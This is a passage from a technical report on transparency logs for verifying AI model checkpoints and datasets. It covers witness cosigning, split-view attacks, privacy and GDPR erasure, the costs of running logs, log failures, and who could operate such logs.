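With witness cosigning, the comparison of histories happens before a user decides whether to accept a statement. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that an organisation send each statement to a group of independent witnesses before publishing it. The witnesses add their signatures, and users' software rejects any statement with too few signatures.

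The software can check the signatures offline, so controlling the victim's internet connection no longer helps an attacker. The attacker can stop the signatures from arriving, but then the software refuses the file. To get the file accepted, the attacker has to steal the keys of enough witnesses or show honest witnesses the false statement.

Syta and colleagues designed CoSi to make the method work with thousands of witnesses. It combines their signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. They also added CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log by changing 315 lines of code.

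Today's witnesses use a simpler design. C2SP, a project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software, defines how a log requests a cosignature and what it means:

1. The log operator sends the witness a new signed tree head, with a consistency proof from the last one that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness saves the new size and root, and signs them together with the current time.
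4. The operator attaches this cosignature to the tree head and passes both on to users.

In the example above, a witness that had signed size 8 with root A would not sign size 8 with root B, because no proof can show that the two are consistent. A witness only has to store one tree head per log, however large the log gets. Each witness adds a separate signature, which is practical because there are so few witnesses, and ten cosignatures take up only a kilobyte or two.

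The time on the cosignature also stops an operator from hiding a new entry by showing monitors an old tree. An operator could otherwise add the doctored checkpoint as a ninth entry, show the nine-entry tree to the victim and keep showing monitors the eight-entry tree. The two trees are consistent, so no proof would fail. But a witness that has signed the nine-entry tree won't cosign the eight-entry tree again, and monitors can reject tree heads without recent cosignatures. This check is easy to forget. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, left it out of the first version of a demonstration log and later added it in 15 lines of code.

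Syta and colleagues suggested that witnesses could also refuse to sign a second file for the same version of a program. Current witnesses are designed to work with almost any log, so they can't make such checks and would countersign a tree with two different entries for version 2 of a model.

### How many signatures are enough?

Suppose there are n witnesses and users' software requires signatures from k of them. A split view needs two conflicting tree heads with k signatures each, which makes 2k in total. If no witness signed both, there could be at most n. At least

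2k − n

witnesses must therefore have signed both, and an honest witness never does that. Up to n − k witnesses can be offline without stopping the log.

With 15 witnesses, the choices include:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must cheat | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

Suppose the software requires signatures from ten of 15 witnesses, and five of the witnesses are dishonest. The operator shows tree A to five honest witnesses and tree B to the other five. Each group sees a log that only grows, so all ten sign in good faith. The five dishonest witnesses sign both trees, so each tree ends up with ten signatures. With only four dishonest witnesses, the operator would need six honest witnesses to sign each tree, or 12 in total, but there are only 11.

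Dishonest witnesses might also refuse to sign in order to stop the log. If f of the witnesses may be dishonest, the log can count on only n − f signatures, so k can't be larger than that. To prevent a split view, 2k − n must be at least f + 1. Both conditions can hold only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Syta and colleagues say they want so many witnesses because of this limit. A group of 15 can tolerate four dishonest witnesses, while a group of just over 3,000 could tolerate 1,000.

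A log may need to keep working when most witnesses are offline. In Valsorda's example, users require signatures from only three of ten witnesses, so two separate groups of three honest witnesses could sign different trees. Monitors can guard against this by requiring more signatures than users do. If there are n witnesses, users require u signatures and monitors require m, then at least u + m − n witnesses must have signed both trees. With u = 3 and n = 10, monitors need eight signatures to ensure that any split view involves at least one dishonest witness. Monitors can follow the stricter rule because they can wait for missing signatures, while a user may be waiting to install something.

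### How many independent witnesses are there?

This arithmetic works only if the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers kept by trusted custodians in different places. TrustFabric, a team at Google, designed the hardware and software and operates the network. The team publishes the designs and logs every software update, so outsiders could notice a malicious one. Even so, Transparency.dev treats the 15 devices as backed by one organisation's reputation. A user who required ten of the 15 signatures would still be relying largely on TrustFabric.

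An earlier TrustFabric project, OmniWitness, had several participants, who found it hard to keep their software and lists of logs up to date. It covered the logs of Sigstore, Sigsum and ArmoredWitness, Google's logs of Android software and of packages for the Go programming language, and LVFS, which distributes firmware updates for Linux computers.

The Witness Network now maintains shared lists of logs, and participating witnesses automatically update their settings from these lists. Valsorda submitted three lines of text to add a log, and a handful of witnesses began to accept that log.

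Many of these witnesses are still for testing. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed a development witness and a staging witness (a rehearsal for the real system) from TrustFabric, with a production witness still in preparation. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, offers a testing witness and a staging witness. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs a staging witness too, and its page *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". The VPN company Mullvad also runs a witness.

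Relying on a test witness is risky because it may lose its data. TrustFabric reserves the right to reset its development witness without notice. After a reset, a witness has no record of which tree it signed before, so it could sign a conflicting one even if its operator is honest.

Valsorda's demonstration log does not fully protect users from its own operator. The log lets people look up encryption keys by email address, and its users' software requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys. By the formula, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. Geomys also runs the log, so it could show one tree to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and sign both as log and witness. There is no sign that it has done so, and the witnesses would still protect users from someone who stole only the log's key. To guard against the operator, users' software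 should ignore the Geomys witness and require cosignatures from both of the others, but either could then stop the log by going offline. The TrustFabric witness is the development one that may be reset.

### Which defence suits AI models?

Witnesses suit model downloads better than gossip or receipt auditing. Gossip works best when many users exchange tree heads often and with different parties. Far fewer people download models than use browsers, and a company might download a model once and run it for months on servers that can't reach the wider internet. Those servers couldn't gossip, but they could still check the witnesses' cosignatures stored in the model's signature file.

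The publisher would collect the cosignatures once, when signing the model, and Valsorda found that this took less than a second for the demonstration log. Hashing Llama-3.1-405B takes half an hour, so even a delay of several seconds would hardly matter. Sigsum, a log design for signed file hashes, already includes a form of witness cosigning.

Receipt auditing would need a trusted company to collect reports from users. A firm could feasibly report every model it downloads instead of a random sample, so detection would not depend on chance. But the reports would reveal which models the firm uses, and the auditor might discover the attack only after the model was running.

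Rekor, the log that Sigstore uses for models, is only partway to using witnesses. When Sigstore announced version 2 in October 2025, it promised to add witnessing soon. The release notes for version 2.0.1, from 10 November, list "Enable log witnessing". But neither those notes nor Sigstore's announcement that version 1 will remain the default shows that the public log collects cosignatures, or that users' software requires them. Unless the software requires them, an attacker can leave them out.

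A publisher who signs a model with Sigstore's default settings therefore still relies on Sigstore to show everyone the same log. OmniWitness covers Sigstore's log, but that doesn't help someone who checks only the ordinary proof.

In the meantime, users can do a simple form of gossip themselves, because the model.sig file contains the evidence from the log, including the signed tree head. Two companies that use the same model can compare their files, and either can later request proof that the log's current tree extends the one in its file. Sending the whole file to an investigator also avoids the false-alarm problem, because it includes the signature made in the publisher's name as well as the tree head. This wouldn't stop the first victim from installing a doctored checkpoint, but the file is still worth keeping after it has been checked, because it may be the only copy of the evidence.

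## What do public logs give away, and can they forget?

Public logs can reveal names, dates and business plans. Removing an entry doesn't reliably erase this information, because anyone may have copied it before the operator took it down. Publishers can avoid most of the harm by logging cryptographic commitments instead of readable facts, but this also makes entries harder for outsiders to check.

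### Server names

When a company gets a public certificate for an internal server, the server's full name goes into the logs. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the names on almost all known certificates. They found the names of 376 sellers for a multi-level marketing company, more than 130,000 usernames from seven websites, and 5,861 email addresses that an IBM database service had turned into server names. A seller who leaves the marketing company can't remove their name from the logs.

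A company can keep individual subdomain names out of public certificate logs by using a wildcard certificate, which covers every name of the form *.example.com. The wildcard covers only one level, so a longer name such as www.alice.example.com needs another certificate.

Engineers also proposed hiding part of each domain name in the log. Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *CT Domain Label Redaction*, argued that people looking for rogue certificates mainly need the registered domain, such as example.com. But Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, had already pointed out that without limits a CA could log a certificate for "*.?.com", where "?" marks the hidden part, from which domain owners would learn nothing. One option would have allowed "?.secret.example.com" but not "?.example.com", because the latter could hide a rogue certificate for the company's main website or mail server. Nick Lamb,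 a domain owner, replied that CAs would misapply any such rule and then make excuses.

Stradling and Messeri's draft expired in July 2017. *Use of Name Redaction for Mass Devices* (Ito and Ramirez, 2018) proposed redaction again, this time for mass-produced devices, but neither draft became a standard. Hidden names would cause the same problem in a log of models, because a publisher can't object to a forged entry that it doesn't recognise.

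### Signers' email addresses

Rekor, Sigstore's public log, stores each signer's certificate, which often contains an email address, and Sigstore promises that nobody can remove the log's contents. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) reports that plans to use Sigstore for Ruby and Rust packages stalled partly because of privacy concerns.

A company can sign through an automated build job, which has its own identity, so that no employee's address appears in the log. Individuals could open a separate account to sign with, but they would have to keep it secure, and the new account wouldn't help someone who had already signed under their usual address.

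Speranza hides the signer's identity from the public. It was designed for software packages, but with a hub in place of the package repository it would work like this:

1. The hub privately records who may publish each model, and publishes only a commitment to that person's identity.
2. The publisher logs in, and the certificate authority issues a certificate containing a new commitment to the same identity.
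3. The publisher makes a zero-knowledge proof that both commitments hide the same identity.
4. The user checks the signature, the certificate and the proof.

The commitments have the form gᵐhʳ, where m is the identity, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed elements of a group. If the certificate uses a different random number, s, then dividing one commitment by the other gives

gᵐhʳ / gᵐhˢ = hʳ⁻ˢ

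The identity cancels out, so the publisher can prove that the identities match by proving that it knows r − s. Speranza's full proof also shows that the publisher knows the identity. In a test with 3.2 million packages, signing and checking each took less than half a millisecond.

Speranza stops publishers from searching the log for certificates issued in their name, because every certificate contains a different commitment. An attacker who controlled both the certificate authority and a publisher's hub account could publish a malicious model without leaving a log entry that the publisher would recognise. Merrill and colleagues accept that this makes Speranza weaker than Sigstore if the certificate authority is compromised.

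A permanent pseudonym would be a compromise. The publisher could search the log for it, but everyone could see which models came from the same person. A pseudonym is probably the better choice for most individuals who publish models, because they could still discover that someone had stolen their identity.

### Looking something up in private

Anyone who asks a log for an inclusion proof shows the operator which entry interests them. Treitz and Künnemann found that this is partly why browsers don't request these proofs. A company's request could reveal which model it plans to use.

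The best remedy is for the publisher to distribute a stapled proof with the model, like the one in Meiklejohn and colleagues' model.sig file. The log operator then learns nothing about the user, although the hub's operator still knows who downloaded the model.

A stapled proof can't reveal anything logged later, such as a second entry for the same version or a report that a quantised copy doesn't match its original. The user has to search the log to find those.

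A proxy can hide a user's identity from the log operator, and encrypting the request so that only the log operator can read it hides the query from the proxy. Whoever runs the proxy could still work with the log operator to link the user to the query by combining their records. A proxy also doesn't help when the query itself is sensitive, such as a lookup of an unreleased model's hash.

Private information retrieval hides the question. Suppose two servers hold the same eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and a user wants entry 5:

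1. The user picks a random set of entries, such as 1, 4 and 6.
2. The user asks the first server to combine those entries with XOR, an operation on bits in which combining the same value twice cancels it out.
3. The user adds entry 5 to the set and asks the second server to combine 1, 4, 5 and 6. (If the random set had already contained entry 5, the user would have removed it instead.)
4. The user combines the two answers. Entries 1, 4 and 6 cancel, leaving entry 5.

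Each server sees only a random set of entries, so neither can tell which entry the user wanted unless they compare requests. But each has to process about half the log for every request. With a billion entries of 1 kilobyte each, that is 500 gigabytes. Newer schemes can use one server or do much of the work in advance, but they still need far more computing resources than an ordinary lookup.

A log that contained only AI models might not need any of this. A million entries of 1 kilobyte would take up 1 gigabyte, less than many checkpoints, so users could download the whole log and search their own copy. That is much harder with Rekor, which mixes models with all kinds of software.

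### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. Exceptions include legal claims, freedom of expression and some research.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considers how this applies to records that are hard to change in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse and advises against storing personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or hashed form. An organisation that does so should design the system so that it can make the remaining data anonymous on request.

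One operator can add entries to a transparency log without the agreement of other computers, so the log isn't a blockchain and the guidelines don't fit it exactly. But the GDPR applies to personal data in any database, and the same remedies could work.

The EDPB considers a salted hash of personal data to be personal data, even if the organisation stores the salt elsewhere. Once the organisation deletes the salt, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data". This assumes that the hash function remains secure and that the salt was long, random and never leaked. The EDPB generally considers an unsalted hash inadequate for a public blockchain.

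A commitment of the form gᵐhʳ gives the person stronger protection. For every possible record m, some value of r produces the same commitment, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which record it was. But a large quantum computer could let a dishonest developer open the commitment to a different record, and a salted SHA-256 hash is safer against this.

### Personal data for whom?

A 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, complicates the question of whether a hash is personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of these comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them about this.

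In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected their comments. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

On this reasoning, a salted hash could be personal data for the developer who has the salt and anonymous for everyone else. However, anyone can read a public log. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that applies the ruling to the GDPR, say that organisations may have to consider investigative journalists, rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. For the data to count as anonymous, the chance that any of them could identify someone must be insignificant,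 but it need not be zero. If the chance later becomes significant, the data becomes personal again, but the developer can't withdraw a published hash.

The law may also change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB opposes a separate proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports.

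Logging only the dataset's root reduces the risk, because the public then never sees a hash of any one person's record.

### Removing one person from a dataset

Suppose a private dataset has eight records, numbered 0 to 7, and record 5 is a forum post in which a woman describes her illness. The developer has salted every record and logged the root of version 1. The woman asks the developer to remove her post.

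| Item | Who has it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Record 5 and its salt | The developer | The developer deletes them, including from backups |
| Leaf 5 | The developer | The developer can keep it, because proofs for record 4 need it |
| Root of version 1 | Everyone | It stays in the log |
| Root of version 2 | Everyone | The developer adds it to the log |

In version 2, the developer puts a standard "removed" marker in place of record 5. It can then prove to an auditor that it changed nothing else:

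- Old root: combine the old leaf 5 with leaf 4, node 6–7 and node 0–3. The result must equal the root of version 1.
- New root: combine the marker's leaf with the same three hashes. The result must equal the root of version 2.

Changing any of the other seven records would change one of the three hashes, so those records must be the same in both versions. The auditor sees the old leaf 5, but without the salt it looks like a random number.

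The GDPR normally allows a month to respond to a request, so the developer could log one new version a month. If several people's records disappear at once, it is harder to link a change to a particular person.

Deleting the salt doesn't help if someone else has a copy. If the developer once proved to a newspaper that record 5 was in the dataset, the newspaper has both the record and its salt. The GDPR generally requires the developer to tell such recipients about the erasure, but the log provides no way to make them delete their copies.

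It is harder to erase traces of a record from a zero-knowledge set, because each record's position depends on a secret key that covers the whole dataset. Anyone with the old tree and the key could guess the text of the woman's post, compute its position and see that it was occupied. To prevent this, the developer would have to destroy version 1's key or tree, and could then no longer answer new questions about any record in that version.

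A dishonest developer could also delete the record of a pirated book or a poisoned document and claim that someone had asked for it to be erased for privacy reasons. The "removed" marker shows that a record is gone but not what it was. A regulator or auditor could inspect the request before the deletion, but outsiders would have to trust their judgement.

Erasing a record also doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The log would still correctly link that model to version 1.

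Removing an email address from Rekor would be harder still. The operator could delete the entry's text and keep its leaf hash, and existing proofs would continue to work. But monitors could not tell whether the operator was obeying the law or hiding a forged signature. The address would also remain in the model.sig file and in any copies of the log, such as the one OpenSSF offers to researchers.

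### What dates and sizes tell a rival

Certificate logs have already exposed commercial secrets. Roberts and Levin found more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service by reading server names. They also found a certificate that mentioned "samsungtv" eight months before the media company Discovery released its app for Samsung televisions. For websites that gave each user a separate certificate, they could chart user growth from the dates alone, so hiding the names would not have concealed it.

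A detailed log of AI training could reveal even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer logs a commitment every 2,000 training steps, and the entries arrive six hours apart for 90 days. A rival can work out that the run had 720,000 steps. If the rival correctly guesses that each step used 16 million tokens, it can also estimate the training data at about 11.5 trillion tokens. A long gap between entries might suggest a hardware failure.

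Other entries could reveal plans. If a developer signs a checkpoint as soon as training ends, as CoSAI advises, an entry could appear in a public log months before the release. The number of files in a manifest hints at the model's size. A new dataset version logged soon after talks with a newspaper group might suggest a deal.

| Arrangement | What rivals learn before release | What the public loses |
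|---|---|---|
| Log hashes immediately and explain them after release | When each entry was made | The ability to check the contents before release |
| Log nothing until release | Nothing from the log | Proof of what existed earlier |
| Log one batch every week, even if nothing happened | That the developer uses the log | The order of events within each week |
| Let only regulators read the log | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Independent checking |

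Waiting until release is the simplest option, but it would again let the developer choose the dataset after training.

Weekly batches are a better compromise. The developer collects the week's commitments in a private Merkle tree and logs only the root every Monday. A root is the same size whether the tree contains one commitment or a thousand, so rivals can't see when a training run starts or stops. Random checks of the training would have to wait for the next logged root, a short delay in a run lasting months.

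Batches allow a developer to cheat in a new way, by committing to ten different datasets in one batch and later revealing only the most flattering. To prevent this, the rules could require the developer to open the whole batch eventually, or give each training run a single fixed place in the tree. Released checkpoints should still get their own entries immediately, because users need to check them and there is little left to hide.

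Access for regulators alone would protect secrets best, but regulators could miss serious problems, as the auditors of Symantec's partners did. Regulators could instead get early access to the contents of the weekly batches, while the public sees only the roots. Once a batch was opened, the public could check that nobody had rewritten the records shown to the regulator. Each batch would need a fixed opening date, since some models never leave the company that made them and so have no release date. The log would make it obvious if a developer refused to open a batch on time, but only a regulator or a court could force the developer to comply.

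## Who should run the logs, and who pays?

Logs for AI should have several operators of different kinds. The logs would be cheap to run, and each possible operator has a weakness that another could cover. Certificate logs already have several operators, but most certificate authorities rely on a few of them, and Google has the most say over which logs are accepted.

### Who runs certificate logs

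Treitz and Künnemann counted only seven or eight log operators that browsers trust. Acer listed eight in a talk in October 2025. Five of them (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia) also issue certificates, so they help to police their own industry. The other three are Cloudflare, Geomys and IPng Networks.

Browsers require certificates to be logged by two different operators, and the CA itself can be one of them. Valsorda (2026) found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, while Sectigo used one of its own and one of Google's. To hide a certificate, either CA would need only Google's cooperation.

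Most other large CAs also relied on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly over all the usable logs. Google's CA relied on them because its software was written for an old rule that required a Google log, and Sectigo did because its staff kept a fixed list of logs that they changed by hand. Both promised to update their systems.

Operators can also share a weakness by running the same software. Most logs of the newest design run one of two programs, Sunlight or TesseraCT. In 2025, a TesseraCT bug put wrong data into two entries of a log run by IPng Networks, and IPng had to retire the log. Cloudflare wrote its own program, but Chrome rejected the resulting logs because of intermittent outages, according to a Cloudflare engineer's reply to Vasily (2026) in *Static CT Logs*.

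### Who decides which logs count

A log is of little use to a certificate authority unless browsers accept its receipts. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator applies on a public bug tracker and declares that it is independent of the existing operators. Google then tests whether the log stays online, only grows and shows everyone the same contents. Google can remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

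Mozilla tells log operators to apply through Google's programme but keeps the right to disqualify a log itself (Wilson, 2026, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Apple decides for itself which logs to accept and has no public tracker. When two new DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list in late 2025, Ayer could not tell whether DigiCert or Apple was responsible. Certificates that relied on either log did not work on Apple devices.

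Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* prohibits other software makers from using Google's list of logs to reject certificates, because earlier updates to the list had broken other companies' apps. The Russian company Yandex has its own *Certificate Transparency policy* for its browser.

Google therefore sets the most influential rules, tests the logs and runs some of the busiest ones. For AI models, the company that writes the software for downloading and loading them would have equivalent power. Competing developers would have reason to object if that company could drop a log without explanation. A published list of requirements, a right of appeal and a notice period would make the arrangement easier to accept.

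Google Chrome requires certificate authorities (CAs) to log their precertificates, but only recommends that they log final certificates or contribute to the "health and diversity" of the log system. A CA can therefore use other organisations' logs for free.

### What a log costs

*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was paying nearly $1 million a year for cloud services to run its older logs, which kept their entries in databases. By 2025, Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, and each six-month section of a log took up 7–10 terabytes.

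Monitors that tried to read a whole log could overload its database, so operators limited how fast anyone could read. This delayed the discovery of rogue certificates. Several important logs also missed their deadlines for adding entries. Encryption Consulting reports that Let's Encrypt closed its older logs on 28 February 2026 and now uses a newer design.

The newer design, the Static CT API, publishes the log as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 entries, or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. A full tile never changes, so any web server can serve it without searching a database. The operator also adds each certificate to the tree before issuing the receipt. The CA waits slightly longer for the receipt but no longer relies on a promise to add the entry later.

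Geomys runs a Certificate Transparency log, Tuscolo, for $10,000 a year, including hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth. Valsorda says in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that one server is enough. In June 2026, Tuscolo used 314 GiB of storage and sent 400–800 megabits a second. Google's policy requires a log to be available 99% of the time, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months. Valsorda thinks one person working office hours could probably meet that requirement.

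Only part of the hundredfold difference in cost is due to the new design, because Let's Encrypt was renting cloud servers and Geomys has its own. MerkleMap, a company that monitors the logs, disputes Let's Encrypt's account altogether in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service costs $27,600 a year, and that the whole database should cost at most $200,000. It suspects that most of the remaining $800,000 would have to be bandwidth, which Aas never mentions. It also points out that Amazon's cloud business sponsors Let's Encrypt and would benefit from a design that stores files in the cloud.

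The storage figure doesn't cover the large, expensive database servers that Aas says it takes to read so much data quickly. But MerkleMap is probably right that bandwidth matters. Valsorda reports that older logs sent out 1–2 gigabits a second. Over a year, that is about 4–8 million gigabytes, or 200–400 copies of a 20-terabyte log. At an illustrative price of 5 cents a gigabyte, that much bandwidth would cost $200,000–$400,000.

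Let's Encrypt could therefore have saved money by moving to a cheaper host, as MerkleMap suggests. The new design should also save money, because it uses almost 80% less bandwidth, according to Valsorda. Aas gives no breakdown of the bill, so outsiders can't tell how much each change would have saved.

MerkleMap also refuses to monitor any log that runs Sunlight. It objects that Sunlight accepts any 32 bytes as the seed for its secret key, even 32 zeros, so a damaged file could silently produce a guessable key. The refusal had little effect in April 2026 because Apple still required at least one receipt from an older kind of log. If Apple drops that rule, MerkleMap's customers could miss certificates that appear only in Sunlight logs.

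### How big would an AI log be?

A log of AI models and datasets would be tiny compared with a certificate log. One certificate log, Nimbus2026, held 5.5 billion entries in mid-2026 and was growing by about 610,000 an hour, according to Cloudflare. If publishers everywhere logged 10,000 checkpoints and datasets a day, they would add 3.65 million entries a year, about as many as Nimbus2026 gains in six hours.

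Detailed training records would make little difference. A 90-day training run with an entry every six hours produces 360 entries. At 1,000 such runs a year, that would add 360,000 entries, about as many as Nimbus2026 receives in 35 minutes.

At 1 kilobyte per entry, the log would grow by about 4 gigabytes a year, so an ordinary laptop could hold decades of it. Staff would cost far more than equipment. Suppose, as an invented example, that five operators each spend $10,000 a year on equipment and $150,000 on staff who keep the log running and answer questions. Together they would spend $800,000 a year, or $40,000 per developer if 20 developers share the cost. This excludes the much larger cost of investigating whether the entries are true.

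### When a log fails

Certificate logs fail fairly often, usually by accident. Several of DigiCert's logs broke down in spring 2025. Blevins (2025) explained in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that the company had planned for the previous year's traffic, but new entries were arriving at 2 to 2.5 times the expected rate. One log, Nessie, needed at least 20,000 disk operations a second, but its disks were set to handle 10,000. Some certificates were still missing from its tree after several days.

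Alerts about Nessie's slow responses began on 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed too many alerts, gaps in training and confusion over who was responsible.

Meanwhile, Chrome's receipt auditing kept finding certificates that had valid receipts from two other DigiCert logs but were missing from those logs. Chrome retired both logs in April (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*). DigiCert had warned that a fourth log, Yeti 2025, might also fail. It failed, and Chrome retired it in July (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

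Certificates with receipts from these logs kept working if they also had a receipt from a log that Chrome had not retired. But CAs could no longer rely on the retired logs for new certificates, and a replacement log takes about 100 days to pass Chrome's tests and reach users.

A single wrong bit can also make a log fail. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) reports that his monitor computed a different root from the one DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log had signed. He traced the mismatch to one entry among more than 65 million. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped one bit of that entry's hash before the operator signed the tree head.

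DigiCert could not repair the log. To match the signed root, it would have needed a certificate with the faulty hash, which nobody can make. If it had signed a corrected root for the same number of entries, it would have appeared to be showing a split view. The rules that prevent operators from rewriting a log's history also prevent them from correcting honest mistakes. Valsorda likewise warns operators not to restore a log from a backup, because the older copy would lack entries for which the log has already issued receipts.

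A certificate can stop working even if it has receipts from several logs. In May 2022, the website wausaudl.com stopped working in Chrome even though its certificate had receipts from four logs. The certificate was valid for 27 months, and by May 2022 Chrome had retired all four logs, as Ayer explained in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022* (2022).

This problem would be worse for AI models, because people may use a checkpoint for many years and its signature file normally contains proof from only one log. Publishers could reduce the risk by entering each model in two logs with different operators. Users' software would also need to keep a record of retired logs to check old proofs.

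### How Sigstore is run

Sigstore, which runs the main log for signed models, belongs to OpenSSF. OpenSSF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit whose member companies pay dues. Sigstore has a technical steering committee, and engineers whose employers use the service do much of the work.

This arrangement gives publishers a free log that no single company owns. But funding for extra work isn't guaranteed. For example, Sigstore's maintainers had to apply for a grant to finish rekor-monitor. Some companies that support Sigstore also release models, so they help pay for a check on themselves.

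Chrome requires a certificate to have receipts from at least two log operators, but Sigstore's default settings rely on a single log. A second operator, perhaps a university or a hub, could run the same free software.

### Who could run logs for AI?

The table compares seven possible operators. Legal reach means the power to make developers use the log or answer questions about their entries.

| Operator | Independence | Who pays | Staying power | Legal reach | Acceptability to rival states |
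|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None from its own models | The developer | Ends if the company closes | None over others | Low |
| Hub | Good, except for tampering by the hub | The hub | Depends on its business | Can remove models from its site | Fairly low |
| Industry consortium | Good towards each member, poor towards the industry | Members | Good while members stay | Contracts with members | Low if most members are from one country |
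| Nonprofit | Good if developers are not the main donors | Donors | Depends on donors | None | Moderate |
| National agency | Good towards developers, poor towards its government | Taxpayers | Good, but governments can change policy | Strong at home | Low |
| International body | Good | Member states | Good once it exists | Whatever states agree to | High |
| Public blockchain | No single operator to trust | Publishers, through fees | Depends on the blockchain's popularity | None | Mixed |

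Certificate logs offer some evidence about four of these. DigiCert and Sectigo are like a developer because they log certificates they issue themselves. Cloudflare resembles a hub because it delivers other people's websites. Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit, and Sigstore is close to an industry consortium. There is no similar evidence for a national agency or an international body.

Size doesn't seem to determine how well an operator runs a log. IPng Networks names three people as the operators of its certificate logs, and Valsorda reported 100% uptime for a Tuscolo shard. DigiCert is a large company with a rota of engineers, but it overlooked warnings for days. An operator does need to last. Valsorda advises anyone who starts a certificate log to plan for at least three years, but a log for models would need to last far longer. Donors could help by paying for ten years in advance.

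A developer should not be the only operator of the log that records its models, but it could usefully run a log for its competitors. A hub is a convenient choice because it already stores the files, but a hub that also ran the log could replace a model, vouch for a false identity and log the result. This would be harder to hide if someone else ran the log.

A national agency could require entries and demand the records behind them. But a foreign developer might fear that the agency would delay its entries, study their dates or secretly sign a false history for an intelligence service. An international body would be more acceptable to rivals, but states could spend years negotiating its rules. The body might do more good by approving and inspecting logs that other organisations run, since control over the list of accepted logs matters so much.

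Rival states' distrust of each other could also make entries harder to hide. Users' software could accept a model only with proofs from two logs, one in the United States and one in China. To hide an entry from the public, someone would have to corrupt both operators, which are unlikely to cooperate. But either government could order its log to reject the other country's models. A third log in a neutral country would prevent one government from blocking models this way if the software accepted proofs from any two of the three, but an attacker could then choose which two to corrupt. Independent witnesses would provide a further check.

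### Could a blockchain do the job?

A blockchain could replace the log operator with a large network of computers that all keep the same record. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017), in *Contour*, designed such a system for software downloads, using Bitcoin:

1. The publisher puts the hashes of its files in a Merkle tree and places the root in a Bitcoin transaction.
2. The network adds the transaction to a block, which has a Merkle tree of its own.
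3. The publisher sends each user the file with two inclusion proofs, one from the file to the publisher's root and one from the transaction to the block.
4. The user's software checks both proofs against its own copy of the block headers, the short summaries that link the blocks together.

One 235-byte transaction can cover any number of files. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn estimated that logging the packages of Debian, a version of Linux, would cost less than $17 a day.

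An attacker would normally have to outcompute the rest of the Bitcoin network to show a victim a different history, at an estimated cost of about $2 billion. But an attacker who controlled the victim's internet connection could cut the victim off from the real network and supply false blocks. That would cost about $8.3 million if the attacker had a week and the victim's software allowed gaps of more than a day between blocks. If the software raised an alarm after three hours without a block, the cost would rise to about $92 million. These estimates date from December 2017, and the cost of an attack changes with hardware and electricity prices.

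Contour's main advantage is that nobody has to choose the operators or witnesses. But Bitcoin stores only the roots, so other organisations still have to keep the entries and files, and someone has to pay them. The user's software also needs recent Bitcoin block headers, which is a problem for companies that run models on servers without internet access.

Some governments may not accept a blockchain either. China, for example, has banned cryptocurrency trading and mining. A blockchain would work better as an addition to ordinary logs. If an operator put its log's root on a blockchain once a week, outsiders would have another copy to compare, and the logs would keep working if the blockchain became unavailable.

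### Looking after a log for decades

Operators close certificate logs regularly. Each shard accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, so after that period nobody needs the shard for browsing. When Geomys closed a Tuscolo shard in January 2026, Valsorda tried to give the Internet Archive a copy, but it exceeded the archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes. He instead shared it through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from each other.

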